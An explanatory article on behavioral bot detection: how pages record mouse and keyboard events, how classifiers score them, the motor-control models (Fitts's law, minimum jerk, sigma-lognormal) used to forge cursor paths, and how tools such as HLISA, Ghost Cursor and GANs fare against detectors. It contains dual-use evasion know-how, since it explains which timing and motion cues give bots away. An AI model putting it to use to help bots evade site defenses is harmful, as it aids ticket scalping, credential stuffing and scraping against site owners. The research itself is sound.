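# Generated human-like mouse and keyboard input, and attacks on the classifiers that detect bots by behavior

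## What does a behavioral bot classifier measure, and how can its input be forged?

A bot is a program that uses a website without a person controlling it. Some bots index pages for search engines. Others try out stolen passwords, buy up tickets or copy content in bulk, and site owners want to keep those out. The familiar test is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, though software has become good at solving it. Behavioral detection requires nothing of the visitor. A script on the page records how the visitor moves the mouse, types and scrolls, and a behavioral classifier, a model trained on examples of people and bots, scores the record as human or automated. *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2020) calls the puzzle "active" detection and the recording "passive". People who run bots have responded by generating mouse and keyboard input that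 resembles a person's, and researchers study both the detection and the forgery.

### What the page records

A web page receives mouse and keyboard input as separate events, short messages from the browser that each have a type and a time. According to *Pointer Events*, a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many web standards, a mouse event includes the cursor's position in whole numbers, the state of the buttons, and whether keys such as Shift are down. Moving the mouse produces a series of mousemove events. A click produces mousedown, mouseup and click, in that order. For the keyboard, W3C's *UI Events* (2026) requires a keydown event when a key is pressed and a keyup event when it is released.

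The drafts do not specify how often mousemove events arrive. The rate depends on the browser, device and platform, so the same hand movement can produce many events on one computer and few on another. This makes it harder to train a classifier, because what looks like a difference between visitors may be a difference between their machines.

The time-stamped list of events is called the event stream. In this invented example, a visitor moves the mouse to a text box, clicks on it and types "hi". The example omits most of the mousemove events to keep the arithmetic short.

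| Time (ms) | Event | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | mousemove | position (100, 400) |
| 120 | mousemove | position (244, 340) |
| 220 | mousemove | position (320, 340) |
| 400 | mousemove | position (400, 400) |
| 520 | mousedown | left button |
| 610 | mouseup, click | left button |
| 1,200 | keydown | h |
| 1,310 | keydown | i |
| 1,325 | keyup | h |
| 1,410 | keyup | i |

Path efficiency is the straight-line distance from the first point to the last, divided by the length of the path the cursor took. The first step covers 144 pixels across and 60 up, so its length is √(144² + 60²) = 156 pixels. The other two steps are 76 and 100 pixels long. The whole path is 332 pixels long and the straight line is 300, so the efficiency is 300/332, or about 0.90. A perfectly straight movement has an efficiency of 1.

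The cursor travels 332 pixels in 0.4 seconds, a mean speed of 830 pixels per second. It covers the first step at 1,300 pixels per second and the last at about 560. Acien and colleagues describe human movements similarly, with an early acceleration, a later deceleration and a slow correction close to the target.

Hold time is the time between pressing and releasing a key or button. Here it is 90 ms for the mouse click, 125 ms for "h" and 100 ms for "i". The inter-key interval, from one key press to the next, is 110 ms. The visitor pressed "i" 15 ms before releasing "h", an overlap called rollover that occurs very often in typing.

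*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports a mean hold time of 97 ms and a mean "inter-key latency" of 120 ms for 56 students. This latency appears to run from the release of one key to the press of the next. By that definition, the latency in the example above is −15 ms, and the students' mean interval from press to press would be about 218 ms. Copying the 120 ms figure into a table of press-to-press intervals would make the students appear to type almost twice as fast as they did.

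Researchers also have to decide where one action ends and the next begins. The survey *Mouse Dynamics Behavioral Biometrics* (2022) describes the usual practice of grouping raw events into actions, such as movements, drags and scrolls, before computing features. Wang and colleagues end a movement at a click or after 250 ms of stillness, and a different cutoff would give different features. The events of one action, such as a cursor movement or a typed sentence, make up a trace, and all the events of one visit make up a session.

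### From features to a score

One way to give a classifier input in a consistent format is to reduce each trace or session to a fixed list of numbers, called features. Wang and colleagues use 50, with 24 for the mouse, 16 for typing and 10 for scrolling. Most are simple statistics, such as the mean hold time, the range of scroll distances and the number of presses of the delete key. A standard classifier then learns from labeled examples which combinations are typical of people and which are typical of bots. For example, a random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features. The share of trees that classify the input as a bot's can serve as the score.

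The other way is to give the model the raw sequence. Acien and colleagues test recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, alongside classifiers of the first kind. The raw sequence includes details that are lost in averages, such as whether a movement speeds up early or late. Two movements can differ in this way and still have the same efficiency and mean speed.

When a visitor never types, there is no hold time to compute. Wang and colleagues enter −1 instead, while *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) adds a column that marks whether the value exists. Either way, the classifier can use the absence itself, which can help detection but can also mislead. In the 2026 experiment, the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, while the automated sessions included forms and logins. A classifier could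 therefore have scored well by learning that people do not type. Because of this risk, the researchers removed the features that depended on the task and found that detection held up, a check that some other results in this field lack.

The site's owner sets a threshold, and the detector flags any sample that scores above it as a bot. A lower threshold catches more bots but also flags more people. The false-positive rate is the share of real people wrongly flagged. ROC-AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that the detector scores a random bot sample higher than a random human one. If two people score 0.2 and 0.6, and two bots score 0.5 and 0.9, the bot scores higher in three of the four possible bot-person pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

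ROC-AUC counts thresholds no site would use. A shop that accepts a false-positive rate of 1% needs to know how many bots the detector catches at that rate, and two detectors with equal ROC-AUC can differ a lot there. A catch rate reported without a false-positive rate is even less informative. Choudhary and colleagues found that a classifier using a single feature caught every AI-driven session in their data, but it did so by labeling every visitor as AI-driven, and its ROC-AUC was 0.50.

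### Why a 1% error rate can be a lot

Suppose a site gets 10,000 visits, 5% of them from bots, and its detector flags 90% of bot visits and 1% of human visits. It will flag 450 of the 500 bot visits and 95 of the 9,500 human visits, so about one in six of the 545 flagged visits will be human.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common bots are. If bots make up 0.5% of visits, the same detector catches 45 of them and flags about 100 people, so more than two thirds of its alarms are false. On a test set that is half bots and half people, only about 1% of its alarms would be false. Test sets tend to be closer to that even split than to a real site's traffic. Choudhary and colleagues, for example, use equal numbers of people, bots and AI-driven sessions. The share of correct alarms reported in a paper therefore does not carry over to a website. The false-positive rate, which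 is the share of people wrongly flagged, can carry over if the people in the test resemble the site's visitors.

A 1% error rate can be per trace or per session, so a comparison between papers has to start by checking which one each paper reports. Many experiments score one trace at a time. If a site scored 20 cursor movements per visit and flagged anyone with even one movement classified as a bot's, a 1% error rate per movement would wrongly flag about 18% of human visitors, assuming the errors are independent. Sites can avoid this by combining the scores before deciding, and Acien and colleagues propose standard methods for doing so.

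### Human or bot, and which human

Much of the research on mouse and keyboard behavior is about authentication, which means checking that the person at the keyboard is the owner of the account, rather than about detecting bots. The two tasks share data, features and vocabulary, and the literature mixes them freely. For example, Wang and colleagues take their mouse features from a paper on verifying users and their typing measures from one on identifying people by their keystrokes.

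Authentication needs features that stay stable within one person and vary between people, while bot detection needs features that nearly everyone shares and that are hard for a program to produce. Acien and colleagues rate mouse movement low on uniqueness and high on what it reveals about how the nervous system controls muscles. If they are right, mouse movement is poorly suited to telling people apart but promising for distinguishing people from scripts.

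An attacker must imitate a particular person to fool an authentication system, but a bot only has to pass for some human. A recording of a stranger's mouse movements should fail authentication, but it might pass bot detection because a human hand produced it. High accuracy at recognizing users is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can stop bots.

### Ways of forging the input

The simplest bots don't try to imitate human input, so a classifier could detect them with almost any behavioral feature. In the unmodified sessions that Choudhary and colleagues recorded, the cursor jumped to its target and clicks lasted under 2 ms.

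With a little effort, a programmer can write a heuristic mimicker, a program that follows rules such as moving the mouse along a smooth curve, waiting a random time between actions, and holding each key for a plausible time. The programmer has to think of every regularity in human behavior, and a classifier can detect the ones left out. For example, delays drawn uniformly from a fixed range cut off abruptly at the ends of that range, while human delays do not.

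A learned generator, which is a model trained on human recordings to produce new traces with similar statistics, spares the attacker some of that thinking. Choudhary and colleagues trained one on 14,342 segments of human cursor movement. Replay resends recorded human input, either unchanged or adapted to a new target, and needs no model. Each trace is then about as human as it can be, although it was recorded for a different page and purpose.

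The last kind of attack targets the detector directly, whereas the other methods try to resemble people. A program varies its input, observes how the detector's score changes, and keeps the variations that score as more human. Acien and colleagues cite earlier researchers who systematically fooled Google's reCAPTCHA v3 by generating mouse movements with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a reward. Because this input only has to score like a person's, it may look odd to a human observer or be flagged by a second detector.

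Few experiments cover the whole range of attacks. Choudhary and colleagues test five levels, from no imitation up to replay, with two versions of a learned generator in between. None of the five optimizes its input against the detector, so perfect detection on all of them does not show that the detector would catch an attack that does.

### What the attacker knows and what the detector has learned

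An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the detector, including its internal weights, and can calculate which small change to a trace would lower its bot score fastest. An attacker with black-box access can only send input, see the detector's verdicts, and learn from them. This attacker can train a surrogate, a copy of the detector, and attack the copy with full knowledge of how it works. Access can also be partial, as in Choudhary and colleagues' scenario, where the attacker knows every feature the detector uses but cannot inspect its weights.

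White-box results show how badly a detector can fail. They are weaker evidence of how often one will fail in practice, since a website does not publish its model and may not tell visitors its verdict. The number of attempts also matters, because an attack that needs 50,000 verdicts is less practical than one that needs 50.

Results can change just as much depending on whether the detector is frozen, with no further training before it meets a new attack, or retrained on samples of that attack. When Choudhary and colleagues trained four classifiers only on data from people and simulated bots, the classifiers missed between 0% and 39% of AI-driven sessions, depending on the model. With such sessions in the training data, they missed none. The researchers attribute this to adding a third category beside "human" and "bot", but they acknowledge in a footnote that a two-way detector would also catch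 the AI-driven sessions if its training set included them under the label "bot". The samples therefore seem to matter more than the extra label for whether the detector raises an alarm.

Both kinds of test are fair. The frozen test shows how well a detector performs on the day a new attack appears, and the retrained test shows how well it performs once the defender has collected and labeled examples of that attack. Outside a laboratory, collecting and labeling those examples is the hard part. A third measurement, transfer, is how well a detector trained on one kind of generated input recognizes another. It gives some idea of how much a defender gains by preparing for attacks that nobody has launched yet.

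### The movement and the messenger

The software that delivers forged movements to the browser can leave traces, called automation artifacts, that reveal the bot no matter how human the movements look.

Browsers expose some signs of automation by design. The *Navigator* pages of MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers, describe a property called webdriver, through which a cooperating browser signals to the page that it is under automated control. Browsers also distinguish the events they generate themselves from those a script creates. A script can create a mouse event at any position, but the browser marks it as untrusted, and under W3C's draft it must not move the visitor's real pointer. In a standards discussion, van Kesteren (2016) said roughly that any event the browser dispatches is trusted, with the script command click() as a notable exception. The untrusted mark exposes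 only clumsy forgeries, because common automation tools drive the browser from outside the page, and the events they cause are marked as trusted.

Other artifacts are side effects of the automation software. Choudhary and colleagues replayed human movements through Playwright, a widely used library for controlling browsers, and their detector still caught all 524 sessions. It did so mainly because clicks arrived without the usual mousemove events before them, and the wheel events that a physical mouse produces never appeared. The researchers conclude that they were detecting the automation software, and they expect their detector to miss input that reaches the browser by a different route. AI browsing agents, in which a language model plans and carries out tasks in a web browser, often leave similar gaps. In Wang and colleagues' recordings, the agents' pointers jump straight to the place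 they click.

This affects how to read almost any experiment on the subject. A study that compares files of coordinates tests only the movement, and its detector may be solving a harder problem than a real site faces. Recording live bots in a browser tests movement and delivery together, so a detector may score perfectly for reasons unrelated to how the cursor moved. To separate the two, a researcher has to hold one fixed, for instance by sending human and generated movements through the same software and checking whether the detector can still tell them apart.

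## How do curves and models of human movement produce a cursor path?

To imitate a person's cursor movement, a program has to choose a path and the time at which the cursor reaches each point on it. Choosing the path is easy because ordinary drawing software can produce a smooth curve. Most of what researchers know about the timing comes from experiments on how people point at things, the best known of which predates the computer mouse.

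### How long a movement takes

Fitts (1954), in *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System*, asked 16 college men to tap back and forth between two metal plates with a stylus, scoring as many hits as they could in 15 seconds. The men tapped more slowly when the plates were farther apart or narrower. Their speed depended mostly on the ratio of distance to width. When the distance was eight times the width, a tap took 0.392 seconds on average with quarter-inch-wide plates 2 inches apart, and 0.388 seconds with 2-inch-wide plates 16 inches apart.

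Psychologists now call this relationship Fitts's law. MacKenzie (1992), in *Fitts' Law as a Research and Design Tool in Human-Computer Interaction*, recommends this version:

T = a + b × log₂(A/W + 1)

T is the average movement time, A is the distance to the center of the target, and W is the target's width. The logarithm is the index of difficulty, which Fitts measured in bits by analogy with sending information over a noisy channel. The constant a covers time that does not depend on the difficulty, such as the time to press a button, and b is the extra time per bit. Researchers estimate both by fitting a line to measured times, and the values vary a lot with the device and the task.

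Suppose the cursor is 600 pixels from a button 40 pixels wide. Then A/W + 1 is 16, which is 2⁴, so the difficulty is 4 bits. With illustrative values of a = 0.1 seconds and b = 0.15 seconds per bit, the movement takes 0.7 seconds.

Fitts used log₂(2A/W), which gives 4.9 bits for the same button. MacKenzie prefers the other version because it follows the original theorem from information theory more closely and never gives an easy target a negative difficulty. Combining a and b from one version with the logarithm from the other gives the wrong times.

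The law describes averages, so a single movement that takes 0.5 or 0.9 seconds doesn't show whether a person or a program made it. The pattern over a whole session is more useful to a detector. If the distance doubles to 1,200 pixels, the predicted time rises only from 0.7 to 0.84 seconds, whereas a program that moves the cursor at a fixed speed takes twice as long. A website can also check whether a visitor takes longer to reach small buttons than large ones.

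Fitts's law also assumes some error. MacKenzie explains that the analogy with information theory holds when about 4% of attempts miss. If the endpoints are normally distributed, the target is then 4.133 standard deviations wide, so clicks aimed at the 40-pixel button would have a standard deviation of just under 10 pixels.

### Corrections near the target

Movement time depends on a logarithm because, according to the explanation that MacKenzie calls the most accepted, a person makes a series of submovements that each cover the same share of the remaining distance. Experiments suggest that a submovement leaves about 4% to 7% of the distance uncovered. At 7%, a 600-pixel movement leaves 42 pixels after one submovement and about 3 after two. The button extends 20 pixels to either side of its center, so the second submovement ends inside it. Because each submovement shrinks the remaining distance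 by a constant factor, the number needed grows with the logarithm of A/W. If each takes the same time, the total time also grows with that logarithm.

MacKenzie also lists the problems with this account. Some movements contain only one correction, where the model predicts several. The first submovement varies considerably in duration, although the model assumes it is constant. The model is also fully deterministic, so it cannot explain why people sometimes miss. Mouse recordings do show corrections, but their number and timing vary, so a program that inserted them on a fixed schedule would move more regularly than people do.

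### How speed changes along the way

A hand that moves from one point to another speeds up and then slows down, so a graph of its speed looks roughly like a bell. The minimum-jerk model, which Hogan and Flash developed in the 1980s, explains this as a preference for smoothness. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and the model assumes that the hand keeps the total squared jerk over the movement as low as possible. Shadmehr and Wise, in *Supplementary documents for “Computational Neurobiology of Reaching and Pointing”*, give Hogan's formula for the position at time t in a movement that lasts d seconds:

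x(t) = x₀ + D × (10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵), where s = t/d

Here x₀ is the starting position and D is the distance. Differentiating gives the speed, (D/d) × 30s²(1 − s)², which is zero at both ends and peaks exactly halfway, at 1.875 times the mean. Fitts's law can supply the duration, d. For the 600-pixel movement in 0.7 seconds, the mean speed is 857 pixels per second and the peak is about 1,607. The table compares this movement with one along the same straight line at constant speed.

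| Time (ms) | Minimum jerk: distance covered (pixels) | Minimum jerk: speed (pixels per second) | Constant speed: distance covered (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 175 | 62 | 904 | 150 |
| 350 | 300 | 1,607 | 300 |
| 525 | 538 | 904 | 450 |
| 700 | 600 | 0 | 600 |

The two movements follow the same path in the same time, but they differ most near the start and end. In the last quarter of the time, the minimum-jerk cursor covers 62 pixels as it slows to a stop, while the other covers 150 pixels and stops from 857 pixels per second without slowing first.

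A minimum-jerk movement is still too tidy to pass for a typical human one. It is perfectly symmetric in time and arrives in a single stroke, with no correction. The sigma-lognormal model, which comes from Réjean Plamondon's kinematic theory of rapid human movements, allows for both asymmetry and corrections by adding several overlapping strokes together. Acien and colleagues use it to analyze mouse movements. The speed of each stroke is

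v(t) = D / (σ√(2π) (t − t₀)) × exp(−(ln(t − t₀) − μ)² / (2σ²))

D is the distance the stroke covers, and t₀ is the time at which it starts. On a logarithmic time scale, μ sets how late the stroke comes and σ sets how spread out it is. Two more parameters, the angles at which the stroke starts and ends, give it a direction, and the model adds the strokes as vectors. The speed of each stroke rises quickly and falls slowly. With σ = 0.3, a stroke reaches its top speed after 38% of its distance, whereas a minimum-jerk movement always does so at 50%.

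In the example of human movement that Acien and colleagues show, the large strokes come early and the small ones during the final correction, and their sum matches the recorded speed almost perfectly. Each extra stroke adds six adjustable parameters, which makes a close match easier to achieve. The formula does not specify how many strokes to use or which combinations of parameters people produce. So a program that picks each parameter separately from a plausible range can generate movements that no hand would make, even though the model can describe any human movement well.

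None of these formulas includes tremor, the small involuntary shaking of the hand, usually at around 8 to 12 cycles per second. It is unclear how much of it shows up in the cursor data a website receives, because resting the mouse on a desk damps the shaking and the browser reports the cursor's position in whole pixels.

### Bézier curves

Programmers who want a curved path rarely start from motor control. The usual choice is a cubic Bézier curve, a tool from computer graphics with four control points:

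B(u) = (1 − u)³P₀ + 3(1 − u)²u P₁ + 3(1 − u)u² P₂ + u³P₃

As u goes from 0 to 1, the formula traces a curve from P₀ to P₃. The two middle points, P₁ and P₂, pull the curve toward them but usually don't lie on it. Kovács and Antal, in *Egérdinamika-alapú bot detektálás* ("Mouse Dynamics-based Bot Detection"), describe this formula as a common way to draw a curve between two fixed points, which is what a cursor movement needs. Moving P₁ and P₂ at random gives a different curve each time.

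With control points at (0, 0), (200, 150), (400, 150) and (600, 0), the formula simplifies to x = 600u and y = 450u(1 − u), a gentle arch about 112 pixels high at its middle. The arch is 652 pixels long, so its path efficiency is 600/652, or 0.92, close to the 0.90 in the previous section's invented human example.

The curve sets the cursor's path but not when the cursor reaches each point, because the variable u is not time. If the program steps through u at an even rate for 0.7 seconds, the cursor starts at 1,071 pixels per second, slows to 857 in the middle, and speeds up again to 1,071 as it reaches the button. A person does the reverse. The program could instead space the points evenly along the arch, which gives a constant 932 pixels per second. Or it could apply the minimum-jerk formula to the distance along the arch, which makes the cursor speed up and slow down much as a hand does.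 All three versions draw the same line on the screen and can be told apart only by the time stamps or the spacing between recorded points.

### HLISA, an imitation built for web research

Some researchers imitate human mouse movements so that websites don't recognize their automated browsers as bots. They study what the web shows to ordinary visitors, and their measurements go wrong if a site serves the browser something else. *HLISA* (Goßen, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool built for this purpose, the Human-Like Interaction Selenium API, which works on top of Selenium, a widely used library for automating browsers.

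Selenium on its own moves the cursor in a straight line at uniform speed and clicks the exact center of the target. Goßen and colleagues note that an ordinary Bézier curve still looks very artificial. Their tool, HLISA, starts from such a curve, then adds acceleration at the beginning, deceleration at the end and some jitter. It draws click positions from a normal distribution, because choosing a random point anywhere on the button would put some clicks in the corners, where people hardly ever click. According to its page on PyPI, a repository of Python software, HLISA deliberately slows its actions to human speed.

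Goßen and colleagues also compared HLISA with seven other tools and code samples, some of them made for computer games. Seven of the eight could move the mouse, and at least five of those could follow a curve, but only four made the cursor speed up and slow down. The programmers evidently paid more attention to the path's shape than to its timing. That may have been a mistake, because Acien and colleagues later found that the speed profile was the most important parameter when they generated synthetic paths.

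The researchers behind HLISA collected human data only from themselves, and they describe the dataset as extremely small. For example, they measured the positions and durations of clicks by clicking a moving target 100 times. They also name two flaws that matter for detection. HLISA takes its random variation from normal distributions, which human behavior does not follow, and it does not adapt its movements to the target's size or shape, so it leaves out the effect of target size in Fitts's law.

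The paper is still useful for its account of how imitation and detection develop together. At first, bots move faster and more precisely than people can, and sites look for that. Bot authors respond by staying within human limits. Sites then compare visitors with a statistical model of people, and bots start to draw their movements from similar distributions. The researchers place HLISA at this stage. Next, sites can check whether a visitor's habits are consistent with each other, for instance whether someone who moves quickly also clicks less accurately. Finally, sites can compare visitors with their own earlier behavior, though only some sites have enough data to do this and European privacy law may restrict it.

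Goßen and colleagues conclude that imitators can always win by using the same models as the detectors. They did not test HLISA against a behavioral classifier, so this conclusion rests on argument rather than experiment. It also depends on the attacker knowing the detector's model, and they admit that the details of the later stages may not be public.

### What hand-written rules get wrong

The simplest way to add jitter to a cursor path is to shift every point by a random amount, independently of the points before it. The result looks realistic on the screen but not in the data, because a hand that has drifted to the left is usually still on the left a few milliseconds later.

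Added noise has a large effect on acceleration. A program might output a point every 16 ms and add independent noise with a standard deviation of one pixel. When a classifier estimates acceleration from three successive points, that noise alone contributes a standard deviation of about 9,600 pixels per second squared. The acceleration of the minimum-jerk movement above never exceeds about 7,100, so barely visible noise can hide the acceleration of the real movement. Genuine recordings also contain some noise because browsers round positions to whole pixels, but by the same calculation rounding contributes only about 2,800. A classifier trained on real recordings can learn how much noise is normal.

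Many mimickers also leave out corrections, or add them without a reason. A Bézier curve ends exactly at the point the programmer chose, so there is nothing to correct. MacKenzie notes that people stop short of a target more often than they overshoot it, and then make a smaller movement to close the gap. A programmer can add an overshoot and a return to every fifth movement, for example. But if people correct because they have missed, they should correct more often on small, distant buttons than on large, close ones, and a fixed rate does not reproduce that.

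People also slow down at tight bends when they draw curved shapes, with speed roughly proportional to the curvature raised to the power −1/3. A bend eight times as tight halves the speed. Motor researchers call this the two-thirds power law, after the exponent in an equivalent formula for angular speed. The law is of little use for a nearly straight movement to a button, because the predicted speed grows without limit as the curvature approaches zero. It matters more when the cursor changes direction on the way. Many programs choose the curve and the speed separately, so the cursor doesn't necessarily slow down at the turn.

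The timing of events is also hard to imitate. Goßen and colleagues found that Firefox produced mousemove events at a varying rate that did not correlate with mouse speed. A program that writes a point every 10 ms, or picks each gap between points from a hand-made distribution, is unlikely to match this pattern. If a program sends its movements through a real browser, the browser's timing may hide some of the difference.

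### How well do classifiers detect these movements?

Kovács and Antal tested a Bézier generator from a Python package called pyclick, which adds settings meant to make the curves look more human. Their human data came from SapiMouse, a dataset of recordings of 120 volunteers moving the mouse to shapes on a screen and clicking them. For each human movement in the test, they generated a curve with the same start, end and number of points. They trained their detectors only on human movements, reasoning that nobody can collect examples of every possible bot. Such a detector learns what human movement looks like and flags whatever differs from it.

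With ten movements per decision, the ROC-AUC varied widely by detector, from 0.70 for a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the human examples, to 0.96 for the local outlier factor, which checks whether a sample lies in a sparser region than its neighbors. The higher score is good but not enough for most websites, and it may be optimistic because the detectors were not tested on new people. The training and test movements came from different sessions with the same 120 people.

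In November, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) reported in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that an XGBoost classifier they trained could almost perfectly distinguish human mouse movements from those generated by two public heuristic tools. The tools were Ghost Cursor, an open-source program, and the "Humanize" option of CloakBrowser, a modified version of the Chromium browser. XGBoost builds many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. The classifier's ROC-AUC was 0.9999 for both tools.

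The classifier used 11 features of each movement:

- four for the shape of the path: the logarithm of its length, its efficiency, its typical sideways distance from the straight line, and the average angle between steps
- three for timing: the logarithm of the total duration, and the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of the gaps between events
- four for motion: the median and the spread of speed and of acceleration, again on logarithmic scales

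An ROC-AUC this high also limits false positives, because the classifier misorders only one bot-person pair in 10,000. Suppose the site sets the threshold to catch 90% of bot movements. Every human movement the classifier wrongly flags then scores as more bot-like than every bot movement in the missed 10%, and each such combination is a misordered pair. The false-positive rate can therefore be at most 0.1% per movement, which could still add up to about 2% over a visit of 20 movements.

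The bound applies only to people like those in the test. The human movements came from the Boğaziçi Mouse Dynamics Dataset, and the researchers used different participants for training, validation and testing, which is stricter than what Kovács and Antal did. But this left only three people in the test set, and one of them contributed just 32 of its 4,000 pairs of human and generated movements, so the test in effect measured how well the classifier works on two people. For CloakBrowser, the researchers used 1,000 pairs from the validation data instead.

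The classifier may also owe part of its success to a difference between recording systems, because some of its features measure the gaps between events. Nilforushan and colleagues recorded the CloakBrowser movements in a live browser, but the human movements came from an existing dataset with points about 9 ms apart. Another dataset they use has points about 16.4 ms apart. Without a test that rules out an effect from the recording systems, the 0.9999 does not show how much the movements themselves differ.

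Detectors trained only on human data also caught Ghost Cursor. A one-class support vector machine reached 0.995, and an isolation forest, which looks for samples that a few random splits can separate from the rest, reached 0.988. Against pyclick, the same two methods scored only 0.70 and 0.88, even with ten movements to judge. The experiments used different tools and different people, so no single factor explains the gap, but the features are probably part of the reason. Kovács and Antal calculated theirs from changes in position alone, without time stamps, and gave each forged path as many points as the human one. This removed much of the timing information that Nilforushan and colleagues' classifier could use. The same kind of classifier was much worse at separating people from a learned generator that Nilforushan and colleagues built, so the 11 features do not expose every forgery.

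They also do not help a site whose detector leaves them out. Nilforushan and colleagues ran the classifier that Wang and colleagues released with *FP-Agent*, without retraining it, on 30 browser sessions per tool. The average probability it gave that a visitor was human was 100% for Ghost Cursor in an ordinary Chromium browser and 89% for CloakBrowser with its Humanize option. The classifier's features include how much the cursor moves but not its speed or acceleration.

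## What do GANs and other learned generators add to cursor synthesis?

A generator trained on recordings of people can learn patterns that no programmer wrote a rule for, such as how the size of a final correction depends on the speed of the approach. The first learned generators of cursor movement gained little from this. Classifiers trained on their output detected their movements more easily than some simple curves. Later generators' movements are harder to detect, but how much harder depends heavily on the test.

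### How a GAN produces a movement

Several early generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method from 2014 that trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces movements, and the discriminator classifies movements as human or generated.

A movement here is a list of steps with three numbers each: the time since the previous event (Δt) and the horizontal and vertical distances covered (Δx and Δy). The step (8, 5, −2) means that after 8 ms the cursor was 5 pixels further right and 2 pixels higher. Training then repeats the following cycle many times:

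1. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into a complete list of steps.
2. The discriminator takes a mix of human and generated movements and outputs a probability, D, that each one is human.
3. The training program adjusts the discriminator so that D rises for human movements and falls for generated ones.
4. The program holds the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator so that D rises for generated movements. It can calculate how a small change in any Δt, Δx or Δy would affect D, and from that how to change the generator.

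In a formula, where x is a human movement, G(z) is a generated one and E is an average, the discriminator is adjusted to maximize the following quantity and the generator to minimize it:

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Let h(x) be how often people make a particular movement and g(x) how often the generator does. The discriminator's contribution for that movement is h log D + g log(1 − D), which is largest at

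D(x) = h(x) / (h(x) + g(x))

If people make a kind of movement three times as often as the generator does, the best discriminator outputs 0.75 for it. If the generator matches people exactly, the output is 0.5 for every movement, which is no better than guessing. With this discriminator as D, the whole expression equals twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between human and generated movement, minus log 4. The discriminator's score therefore measures how far the generator is from human movement. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and log 2 when they do not overlap.

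This holds only for the best possible discriminator. A GAN's discriminator has limited size and training, and the generator adapts to its weaknesses. A new classifier trained on the finished generator's output may easily detect movements that get past the discriminator, so a fair test needs one.

GANs can also produce too little variety, a failure known as mode collapse. A generator that has found a few convincing movements can keep producing them with small changes. The discriminator should learn to reject movements that appear too often, but the generator can then shift to another narrow set. This cycle can repeat without the generator ever covering the full range of human movement.

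A more practical problem is that a basic GAN turns random numbers into a movement that may end anywhere, while a bot needs one that ends on a particular button. Even a network trained to reach a target makes small errors at each step, and they add up. If each of 50 steps has an independent random error of one pixel horizontally and one vertically, the endpoint will typically be about seven pixels off along each axis.

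### BeCAPTCHA-Mouse

The 2020 study by Acien and colleagues compared a GAN with nine hand-written generators. The human data came from 58 people who each clicked eight buttons in a fixed order 300 times over 30 to 90 days. The researchers used about 5,000 of the movements between buttons, then generated 5,000 movements with the GAN and 5,000 with the hand-written generators.

The function-based generators combined three path shapes (a straight line, a quadratic curve and a logarithmic curve) with three speed profiles (constant, speeding up, and speeding up then slowing down). The researchers set the range of curve parameters by fitting curves to real movements. They also matched the average and spread of the number of points to the human data for each of the eight movements.

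The GAN turned 100 random numbers into a list of positions. It did not output Δt because the points were always 5 ms apart, so speed showed only in the distance between successive points. Both networks used two layers of LSTM units, recurrent units that carry information forward from earlier steps.

The detector's features came from the strokes of the sigma-lognormal model. Acien and colleagues computed the maximum, minimum and mean of each of the six stroke parameters in each half of the movement. Adding the number of strokes gives 37 features. They compared these with six simpler features from earlier work: duration, distance, displacement, average angle, average speed and efficiency. The table gives the accuracy of random forests, each trained on one type of generated movement and tested on more of the same type. The ranges cover the three speed profiles.

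| Generator | 37 stroke features | 6 simple features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 98.7–99.3% | 99.6–99.7% | 99.7–99.9% |
| Quadratic curve | 94.7–96.9% | 95.3–96.8% | 98.0–99.0% |
| Logarithmic curve | 94.7–96.3% | 96.5–97.3% | 98.2–98.9% |
| GAN | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The GAN's movements looked very realistic to the researchers, but the classifier detected them about as easily as straight lines and more easily than either kind of curve. Acien and colleagues suggest that GANs introduce patterns that make the movements detectable.

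In their table, the simple features beat the stroke features for nine of the ten generators, all except the quadratic curve at constant speed, although they write that this happens only for straight lines. Adding the stroke features cuts the errors on the curves from roughly 3–5% to 1–2%. It doesn't improve detection of the GAN, which six elementary measurements can already detect.

Short movements were harder to classify. Accuracy with the stroke features fell as low as 88% when the eight movements were examined separately. A short movement leaves less room for acceleration, deceleration and correction, so it gives the classifier less evidence.

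The results also depended on the classifier. With all ten types of generated movement in the training and test data, a random forest reached 98.7%, a support vector machine 98.2% and an LSTM working directly on the positions 97.3%. A simple feed-forward network and a nearest-neighbor classifier reached only about 92%. The classifiers that used features needed 500 training samples to reach their best results, while the recurrent networks needed at least 2,000 to match them.

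Acien and colleagues argue that generated movements are most useful to the defender, as training data. A support vector machine trained only on human movements classified 59.9% of the test movements correctly, using both sets of features. One trained on generated movements as well classified 98.2% correctly. But the test movements came from the same ten generators as the training movements, so the result shows the gain for a defender who already has samples of the attack. The comparison also changes the type of model, from a one-class support vector machine to an ordinary one.

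A final experiment suggests why the GAN did so badly. The researchers trained four GANs with discriminators of different sizes and then used the discriminators as detectors. The three largest classified between 96.8% and 99.9% of the human and GAN movements correctly. These figures would have been near 50% if training had made the generator's movements close to human ones. The results therefore show that this GAN was weak, and we can infer little from them about what a better one could do.

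### Movements as pictures

In *Web Bot Detection Evasion Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), Iliou, Kostoulas and colleagues trained a GAN on images of mouse movement instead of coordinates. They drew all the movement on a web page as one image, with each pixel's value set to the time until the next event. They then thickened the line and shrank the image to 56 by 56 pixels. The detector was a convolutional neural network, the usual kind for recognizing images.

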